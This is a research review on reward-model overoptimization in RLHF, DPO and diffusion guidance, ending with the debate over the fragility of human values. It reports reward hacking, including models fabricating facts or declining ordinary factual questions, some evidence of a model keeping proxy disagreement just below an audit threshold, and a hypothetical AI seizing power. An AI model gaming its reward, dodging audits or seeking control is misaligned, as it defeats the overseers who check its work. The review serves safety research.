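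The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two of them with different pretraining picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. The reward models also agreed less about the language model's outputs as RLHF went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. These results fit Leo Gao's point in the 2022 dispute that similar accuracy on typical cases does not mean similar behavior under selection.

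Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging across five pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Averaging was usually the best way to combine scores or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse, unlike in the experiment of Coste and colleagues.

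Taking a minimum also requires the reward models' scores to be comparable. Since only score differences matter in training, each model's scores for a prompt can all include an arbitrary constant. If C's constant were 10 points higher than the others', C would almost never supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

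In RLHF, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, and often with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. When the members differed in pretraining, it happened only with the smallest reward models. Scores from a second judge, a PaLM 2 model not trained on the preference data, fell more often than the larger reward model's. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the proxy can therefore understate overoptimization, as Gao and colleagues had warned.

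### Mistakes that members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that RLHF produced even with varied pretraining. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After RLHF, the share rose to roughly half for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Training for accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

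Human labellers slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so RLHF exaggerated a real preference. But the lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. The researchers suggest that ensembles disagree usefully about borderline cases but underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

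Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result about the tilted distribution. If the proxies are unbiased, gold reward approaches its best possible value as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ members. A bias that the members share limits how much gold reward the ensemble can recover. As a simple illustration, suppose that every member overrates an answer by 0.5 and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error of the mean is then

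$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

which is 1.12 for one reward model, 0.67 for five and 0.51 for 100. After the first few members, most of the remaining error is shared.

Image classifiers also share errors. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that pictures altered to make one classifier give any wrong label often fool other classifiers too. Pictures altered to get a particular wrong label almost never got that label from another classifier. Reward optimization is more like the second case because it needs a high score, not just any mistake, which is encouraging for ensembles. But pictures optimized against several classifiers together often did get the chosen label from classifiers outside the group. An ensemble may therefore work better as an independent check than as the optimization target, since optimizing against it selects for errors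 that its members share.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers the explanation that separately trained classifiers pick up similar brittle patterns in the data. The researchers altered pictures slightly so that one classifier assigned them to a different class, relabelled them with that class, and trained networks of five other designs on them. The better a design did on ordinary test pictures after this training, the more often the first classifier's adversarial pictures fooled standard classifiers of that design. Many networks can therefore share an error that looks like a meaningless quirk to people.

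### Evaluators from different model families

Reward models could differ more if they were built from different companies' language models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) tested this with small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They use "rent", a term from economics, for proxy reward that is not matched by gold reward. For RLHF, they trained a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy on comparisons from a shared pool. Qwen proxies were more accurate with the same amount of data, so they used only 3,000 comparisons for the Qwen proxy and 20,000 for the Llama proxy to make the two equally accurate. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models.

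After 600 training steps with a KL penalty, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. The researchers found no sign that training exploited blind spots shared by a language model and a proxy from the same family. Proxies overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations, but this bias did not grow with optimization. The amount of preference data mattered far more. In best-of-64 sampling, the unmatched share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

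Neither proxy could check facts, and each gave high scores to a different kind of bad answer. Language models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

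When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the lower of the two proxies' scores, its answers beat the original model's only 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when it was trained on the Qwen proxy alone. The combination should have worked well, since each proxy gave lower scores to the exploit that the other rewarded. The answers were also longer, at 728 tokens compared with about 420 with the Qwen proxy. Longer answers may have scored well on both proxies, though the paper doesn't test this. The result comes from two training runs and the minimum of only two proxies, so it is weak evidence about larger ensembles.

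Both proxies also failed to penalize agreement with a user's wrong answer, but they did not reward it, and RLHF did not make it more common. The generators that drew extra limbs also seemed to show that an error need not become more common when it is neither penalized nor rewarded.

Some errors are therefore common to more evaluators than others. Changing the fine-tuning seed exposes some of these errors, changing the pretraining seed exposes more, and using a different model family can alter which false answers score well, but all these evaluators can still miss the same flaw.

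Disagreement between proxies can also help select which answers to check when reliable judgments are limited. Wang and colleagues had the gold model audit some answers during training, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Auditing a random 5% of answers raised the win rate from 66.6% to 70.9%. Auditing answers that the Qwen proxy rated much higher than the Llama proxy did raised it to 73.1%, but this rule audited 8.2% of answers and did no better per audit than random selection. Weak evidence also suggested that the language model learned to keep disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit.

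### Training on overrated answers

Adversarially training a reward model is the text counterpart of how Kawar and colleagues hardened their image classifier. A slightly altered photograph of a dog can keep its original label because it still shows a dog, but someone has to decide whether an unusual text answer is bad.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a second reward model to identify answers that exploited the target reward model. They trained a language model to write answers that the target scored highly and the second reward model scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary good answer, and retrained the target from scratch. After two rounds, training a language model in the same way no longer produced exploits.

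The search had worked well on three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of cases, human judges agreed that the target had ranked the answers wrongly. The exploits rarely worked on other reward models, which suggests that they were specific to their targets. But the search favored answers that another reward model scored low, which partly explains the low rate of transfer.

Ordinary overoptimization was much milder than the deliberate search. In a synthetic test, standard RLHF ran for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. At most about 3% of its answers scored above average on the proxy but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model, compared with at least 93% of answers from the deliberate search. Many of the RLHF answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Reward models can therefore contain severe errors that normal training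 seldom reaches.

Removing those errors still helped RLHF, which kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps with the hardened reward models. In the synthetic test, hardening mainly delayed the decline in gold reward and raised its peak only slightly. Hardening did at least as well as the two ensemble methods tested, the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with gold reward among answers from the adversarial search, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Penalizing disagreement therefore helps against strange answers but mostly adds noise among ordinary ones.

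The method used about three times the compute of standard RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the results worse. It also can't find answers that both reward models overrate, so it hardens the target only against errors that an ensemble could have detected.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that hardening the reward model improves RLHF. A language model judge preferred the outputs of models trained with hardened reward models to those of models trained with ordinary ones, and the models trained with hardened reward models drifted less from the prior. Stronger hardening reduced the drift further but did not significantly change the judge's preferences.

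### Retraining as the model changes

One commenter in the 2022 dispute noted that a GAN's discriminator keeps learning alongside its generator. The commenter predicted that the faces would become strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, and that a language model would likewise start to exploit its reward model once people stopped supplying labels. If so, the faces on This Person Does Not Exist look normal partly because the discriminator kept changing, whereas most overoptimization experiments use a fixed reward model.

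Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of retraining. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. In the earlier example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, one round reaches a peak gold reward of 1.79 at 20 nats. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 4.28. If every round continued to its own peak, each would add another 1.79 indefinitely. This can't be right, since a model that already gives good answers has less left to gain. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the formula breaks down over very short distances.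 They also note that retraining does not change the losses captured by $\alpha$, such as those from random noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy. Gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats in the first round, but by the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. The best method trained each proxy on all comparisons so far and restarted the language model from its original version. Proxies trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so more data does not explain all of the improvement.

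The results do not test the formula directly, because restarting the language model means that distances do not accumulate across rounds. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, as the formula assumes, the model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward that did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better evaluator therefore does not necessarily repair a model that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

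Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version. Hardening delays the decline and makes it smaller, which fits an evaluator with many errors that the optimizer reaches one after another. If the failure came only from a few quirks of one network, retraining on correctly labelled outputs should have removed it. Wolf and colleagues had a gold model whose labels were correct by definition, whereas human labels carry the labellers' biases into every new proxy.

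## Methods without a separate evaluator

Developers can train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and they can guide an image generator by comparing its own predictions with and without a label. Neither method gives the optimizer a separate evaluator to exploit, but quality still declines when developers apply either one too strongly. The language model's answers get worse, often before the first pass through the training data is finished, and the images become garish and too similar to one another.

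### A language model as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the tilted distribution $\pi^*$, which is the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty. Solving its formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so $Z$ cancels, and the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

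$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right).$$

DPO puts the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its weights until this formula predicts people's choices. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

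$\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The method loses no generality in theory, because every reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. It is also much simpler than RLHF, because the developer trains one network on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling answers.

Each training step adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, although the probabilities of both can fall. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, which is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one.

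The coefficient $\beta$ still controls how far the model moves. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ two to one, the model must multiply the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $2^{1/\beta}$ to predict this. This factor is about 1,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\beta=0.01$. Most datasets contain each comparison only once, so every preference looks unanimous and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not earlier in training.

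Two related methods limit the margin $z = \hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)$. IPO uses the loss $(z-1)^2$, which rises again if $z$ exceeds 1. SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-z)$, which stays at zero once $z$ reaches 1.

### Quality peaks before the data run out

The DPO paper reported a slight drop in performance late in training and raised overoptimization as a possible cause. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested for this with DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ to vary the amount of drift. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset.

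With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. At that point the models had not seen any comparison twice, so the decline cannot come from memorizing repeated examples.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the reward model mattered a great deal and the language model's size hardly at all. The two results are compatible because in DPO the same network is both the language model and the reward model.

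Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as theirs, so the fit is not evidence for their formula in particular. Neither of these two curves can hold indefinitely, because win rates cannot fall below zero.

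Padding explains only part of the decline, because a length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the peak. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no visible relationship with win rate. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found weak evidence that a separate reward model's validation loss predicts how robust that model is to optimization.

Later experiments found the same pattern in newer models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. With $\beta=0.01$, DPO's performance peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. DPO's accuracy on comparisons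 outside the training data kept improving while its win rate against the original model peaked and fell. The win rate did not fall over the range tested in a run with a separate reward model and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At the same small KL divergence, though, DPO had the higher win rate.

### Answers that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose that, in the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good answer and an exploit, people have compared only the ordinary answer with the good one, and prefer the good one 88% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the loss reaches its minimum whenever the good answer is 0.82 times as likely as the ordinary one, whatever the exploit's probability. Expected gold reward at that minimum is 0.90 if the exploit has a probability of 0.01%, but −2.05 if it has a probability of 50%.

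Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the losses they tested have infinitely many minima because real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. Some of these minima assign probability to answers absent from the data. How the network generalizes determines which minimum it reaches in training. The researchers also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single comparison between two paths. The probability of both paths often fell, and a few paths outside the data gained much of the lost probability. How the probability was divided among paths varied when they repeated the DPO run.

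DPO and reward-model training both use only the compared answers. But in RLHF, the language model then writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so a bad answer can get a low score and become rarer. DPO has no such step, so if the model starts to give a bad answer that nobody compared, the loss does not penalize that answer.

Language models do move probability in this way. In the simplest demonstration, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO to train three models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". The probability of the preferred token fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. When the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

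*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that, with longer answers, the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers declined steadily during training. A bounded version of the loss kept this probability stable on the same data, so the decline is partly due to the form of the loss. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) concludes that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate.

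When preferred answers become less probable during training, any harm depends on which answers gain the probability they lose. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate the preferred answers, so any later change tends to make them less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the probability of these answers fell.

Sampling during training seems to help. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO on a narrow task with a strict output format. DPO often broke the format on unfamiliar requests when $\beta$ was low, while GRPO always followed it, even with no KL penalty. Any malformed answer that GRPO sampled would presumably have scored badly.

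### Attempts to repair DPO

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO limits drift. Near the start of training, the loss contains a term proportional to the square of the difference between the two log-ratios. If the answers came from the current model, this term would push the weights in the same direction as a KL penalty. But the answers come from the prior, so the term covers less of what the model writes as the model changes. In an example with four possible answers, the term and the KL penalty pushed in nearly the same direction at high $\beta$ but could oppose each other at low $\beta$.

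Their remedy multiplies each comparison's loss by $\pi/\pi_0$ for both answers, with a cap on the product. As the model drifts, the answers in the data become improbable, their weights shrink, and training nearly stops. With $\beta=0.01$, training slowed this much at about 30 nats, and quality did not decline. Like the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the remedy works much like early stopping. On Anthropic's dataset, it raised the win rate against the preferred answers from 71.1% to 74.0%, as judged by GPT-4.

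Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimization occurs because comparisons contain too little information or because algorithms use them badly. They argue for the second explanation and propose $\chi$PO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and so changes the implicit reward to

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right).$$

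Raising an answer's implicit reward by $20\beta$ from its starting value requires making the answer 485 million times more likely under DPO, but only about 18 times more likely under $\chi$PO. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained with $\chi$PO performs comparably to the best model that the data cover well and is never much worse than the prior.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, $\chi$PO was the only earlier remedy that avoided overoptimization at low $\beta$. In practice, it won 67.2% of comparisons on Anthropic's dataset, fewer than DPO, but did better than DPO on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, winning 6.85% to DPO's 5.81%. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the original loss but adjusts $\beta$ for each pair, making it larger where the preference label looks doubtful.

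*Ultra-DPO* trains a model on human comparisons and also on the model's own new answers, which the model scores by its implicit reward. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for DPO and 81.6% for GRPO.

The implicit reward is a strange thing to maximize on the model's own samples, because its average there is

$$E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

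The score comes entirely from the model and its own earlier version, and raising it means drifting further from the prior. He and colleagues partly offset this drift with a KL penalty on the same samples. When they reduced the penalty almost to zero, the model overoptimized the score, with KL divergence rising sharply and the win rate falling.

### Guidance without a classifier

A diffusion model predicts the noise in a noisy picture $z$, and its prediction $\epsilon(z)$ also shows how to change the picture to make it more probable. If $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, then approximately

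$$\epsilon(z) = -\sigma\nabla\log p(z), \qquad \epsilon(z,c) = -\sigma\nabla\log p(z|c),$$

where the second prediction uses a label $c$. Subtracting the first from the second and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z) = -\sigma\nabla\log\frac{p(z|c)}{p(z)} = -\sigma\nabla\log p(c|z),$$

which contains the gradient that a separate classifier would have supplied. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans therefore steer with

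$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z,c) + w\,[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)].$$

At $w=0$, the guided prediction is the ordinary labelled prediction. Higher values move it past that point, away from the unlabelled prediction, which is why *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes the method as extrapolation. One network can make both predictions because the developer hides the label at random during training. Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, but 50% worked worse.

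The implicit classifier is only an approximation, because a neural network's noise predictions need not be the gradient of any function, and there may be no classifier that would give the same directions. Strong guidance has drawbacks even with no classifier to attack. On 64×64 pictures, FID improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at $w=0.1$ and then worsened to 12.6 at $w=1$ and 26.2 at $w=4$, while the Inception Score rose from 54 to 260. The pictures became more alike, and strongly guided ones had oversaturated colors.

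A model with one variable can produce both faults. Let $x$ be how red a picture is compared with the average picture. Among pictures labelled "tomato", $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1. Exact guidance samples $x$ in proportion to $p(x|c)^{1+w}/p(x)^w$. The table shows the result when the unlabelled model, $p(x)$, is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2 or 1.

| $w$ | Mean redness (unlabelled variance 2) | Variance of redness | Mean redness (unlabelled variance 1) | Variance of redness |
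|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 11 | 1 |

With an unlabelled variance of 2, guidance makes tomatoes redder and more alike, and their mean redness approaches 2. The ratio $p(x|c)/p(x)$ is highest there, because a picture twice as red as a typical tomato is the most likely to show a tomato. The exaggeration therefore doesn't require an error in either model.

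With an unlabelled variance of 1, redness has no limit. This case does involve an error, since a correct unlabelled model would include the tomatoes and so could not make very red pictures so rare. The same kind of mismatch drove the clusters apart in the two-cluster example from Pfrommer and colleagues (2026). Real samplers only approximate the formula, so the table illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict actual colors.

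### The same ratio in training and in sampling

DPO and classifier-free guidance both score an output by the log ratio of its probabilities under two generative models. DPO uses $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, and guidance uses $\log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$. DPO trains $\pi$ until this score fits a fixed set of comparisons, then samples answers from $\pi$. Guidance leaves both models unchanged and, during sampling, extrapolates from the unconditional model past the conditional one.

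One could extrapolate from a DPO model in the same way. If training had found the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)^{1+w}}{\pi_0(y)^w} \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(1+w)r(y)/\beta},$$

which is what DPO would produce with $\beta$ divided by $1+w$. Strong guidance is thus the counterpart of DPO with a very small $\beta$, provided that both pairs of models are accurate.

A diffusion model is more likely to be accurate than a model trained with DPO. It learns from whole pictures, and its loss rises if it predicts the noise badly anywhere in them. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the labelled model in classifier-free guidance must assign high probability to the full structure of the noisy picture. A DPO model has to get only the difference between two answers right, and can make both of them improbable without raising its loss. Guidance therefore exaggerates the predictions of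 a model that has learned what realistic pictures look like, while DPO can gradually damage the model that generates the answers. A user can also undo guidance by setting $w$ back to 0, but a developer whose DPO run has gone too far needs an earlier copy of the weights.

### What causes the decline

Ordinary DPO does not sample answers during training, so it cannot find high-scoring exploits and reinforce them, as RLHF can. The model's quality still rises and then falls, much as it does in RLHF. This is strong evidence that quality can decline simply because the learned score is unreliable away from its data and training keeps pushing the model further from that data. Gao and colleagues suspected a similar extremal effect in RLHF, where the optimizer also selects answers that the reward model overrates.

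DPO shows some signs of the adversarial pattern. In He and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on new comparisons kept rising while the win rate fell. In the tree experiment, the amount of probability that went to paths outside the data varied between runs. That variation suggests errors particular to one network, but the evidence comes from a toy problem. A better test would be to train several language models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and check whether the same bad answers become more common.

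Separate reward models still have faults. When He and colleagues allowed larger KL divergences, the methods that used a separate reward model eventually agreed with held-out human choices less than half the time, which the researchers attribute partly to exploitation of the reward model. At smaller divergences, however, scoring fresh answers seems to have prevented the decline seen with DPO. Removing the separate evaluator therefore removes something the model can exploit, but also a check on what the model has started to write.

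## What the differences imply for the fragility of value

Training a language model on a slightly wrong score can make its answers worse, but in most experiments they stay far better than random text. According to the fragility argument, a much more powerful optimizer would cause a much larger loss. Whether the measured decline supports that prediction depends on how choosing a plan differs from drawing a face or answering a question. Most of the differences make the results with generated faces less reassuring, but none of them makes a decline in answer quality evidence that a powerful optimizer would produce a worthless future.

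### Learning values, optimizing for them and caring about them

The debate about faces conflated three claims. The first is that human values might be too complicated for a machine to learn. The second is that a machine might learn them well enough for ordinary cases, but what it learned might fail under strong optimization. The third is that a machine might understand human values and still pursue something else.

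The ability of neural networks to generate faces is evidence against the claim that values are too complicated to learn. Ege Erdil, who took part in the 2022 debate, thought this was irrelevant, because a machine that could not learn complicated functions would not be dangerous. Jacob Cannell replied that many people doubted that neural networks could learn such functions when Yudkowsky wrote the early essays. In Cannell's account, Yudkowsky expected AI to grasp human values only after improving itself, which would be too late to choose its goals. Cannell therefore took it as good news that networks became excellent at recognizing patterns before anyone had built a general AI.

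The worry about motivation remains. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's argument that failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training case and diverges elsewhere.

Gold-reward curves test the claim about strong optimization. They also provide a little evidence about learning, since larger evaluators and more data raise the peak, but they cannot show whether a system would pursue the values it has learned. Even best-of-n illustrates the gap between knowing and pursuing. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the language model produced the right answer within its first few attempts, but stronger selection replaced it with a wrong one. The finding that later versions of o3 side more with their grader is better evidence about motivation than these curves are.

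### How wrong, and how strongly optimized

In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguished several versions of the fragility claim. Yudkowsky's original claim and the broader one about slightly wrong values both concern futures that are worthless by human standards. The most general version says that if any two agents' values differ slightly, a future optimized for one will be nearly worthless to the other.

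The general version has clear exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content with the future created by someone who wants as many as possible. People who care mainly about preventing suffering could accept most strange futures that contained little of it. An agent might also care somewhat whether other agents get what they want.

The general version also applies between people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of an ideal experience, or a life inside a machine that simulates one. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures have lost nearly all value. Erdil reached a similar result in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez about Grace's essay. Fernandez suggested measuring how far two people's values differ by

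$$d = u_A(x_A) - u_A(x_B),$$

where $u_A$ is the first person's utility function and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the best possible futures by each person's values. Erdil expected $d$ to be very large even between the two of them, and Fernandez agreed. Carlsmith is more hopeful and expects many people's ideal futures to be much better than paperclips. If that is right, the general argument must be missing some condition on how different the values are.

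By the earlier calculation, a bound on the error at every outcome would keep $d$ small, but a bound at almost every outcome would not. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI controlling two railway switches. Both trains can go straight, either one can turn alone, or both can turn and crash. People value these four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. An AI that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. The paper proves a similar result for continuous worlds, with values running from 0 to 1. However small the allowed error, and however small the share of outcomes that may exceed it, some value function stays within both limits and still leads to the worst outcome when fully optimized. The proof constructs such a function by raising the score in a very small region around the worst outcome.

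Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A prior would also make a thin spike hard to reach. One of their example optimizers produces the tilted distribution, with strength $k=1/\beta$. Suppose the spike has a prior probability of one in a billion and scores 1, while nearly everything else scores 0.9. The spike becomes more likely than everything else only when $k$ exceeds about 207. It always dominates in the limit of unlimited optimization, but no real system operates at that limit.

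According to *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, people who make the fragility claim should specify whether they mean that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, or that a single level is dangerous for every misspecified goal. If each goal has its own threshold, a nearly correct goal could become dangerous only at a level of optimization that no system will ever reach.

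The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned, but that error does not imply a catastrophe. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, however, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple case in which optimizing a reward function that only slightly conflates means with ends produces severe misalignment.

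Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. A restaurant's AI might want both satisfied customers and many meals served. It will never choose a plan if another is better on both counts, but it might still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The damage depends on the worst trade-off available. Reward-model errors resemble this case more than the case of a missing component. A reward model that overrates length still rewards accuracy, and the harm depends on how much accuracy the language model can give up to gain length.

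Carlsmith thinks that even mild optimization can be disastrous if an AI's values are as alien as a desire for paperclips, but that if its values are close to ours, disaster probably requires more extreme optimization. How much more extreme is an open question, and the overoptimization experiments are among the few attempts to measure it. The experiments don't test whether an AI would try to take control, which Carlsmith also asks. If taking over were very easy, an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run world might still do it for the last 1%. In that case, the fragility of value would affect what the AI did with power but not whether it sought power.

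### Errors the judges cannot see

Fernandez put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 60% or 70%, perhaps higher, yet thought the discussion of values was the best part of Grace's essay. Erdil was less worried than Grace and thought it was one of the weakest. Both agreed that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face but cannot reliably judge whether a plan will turn out well. Fernandez gave the example of checking that a diamond is still in a room, since there are many ways for it to look safe when it is not. A commenter added that people are not perfect at recognizing faces either, but agree about them far more than about what makes a world good.

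This difference strengthens the premise that an optimizer gives no weight to what its goals leave out. If judges cannot see that something is missing, collecting more of their labels will not reveal it. Grace's expectation that errors shrink as data grow therefore applies best where people can check the results. Experiments with a gold model study an easier problem, because the gold model is right by definition, but quality can still decline in them.

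Cannell replies that judging may be easier than making. Networks outperformed people at recognizing pictures long before other networks could generate realistic ones. If the same is true of plans, an AI should be able to recognize bad plans before it can produce very good ones. But image classifiers learned from labels that people could check at a glance. Developers can get labels of similar quality for plans with quick, visible results, such as whether a program runs, but not for plans whose effects take decades or whose failures look like successes.

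### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Erdil guessed that one or two in every million faces from This Person Does Not Exist would look very unrealistic. At the lower rate, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. An unrealistic face hardly matters, because the viewer can reload the page and the developer can train on the mistake. But nobody can learn from the failure and try again if an action destroys something irreplaceable.

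A good average on a test does not rule out rare disasters. Suppose each action normally gains 1 unit of value, but one in a million loses 10 million. The true average is about −9, yet a test of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of showing only gains. Gold-reward curves also average over samples, so they are poor evidence about such disasters.

High stakes matter because they take away the chance to correct a goal that turns out to be wrong. They do not make value itself more fragile or affect any of the four premises of Yudkowsky's argument. Cannell proposes correcting the goal before the stakes are high. Developers could run the AI in a simulated world it cannot leave, keep retraining the evaluator as the planner improves, and have the AI generate and judge many more plans than it carries out.

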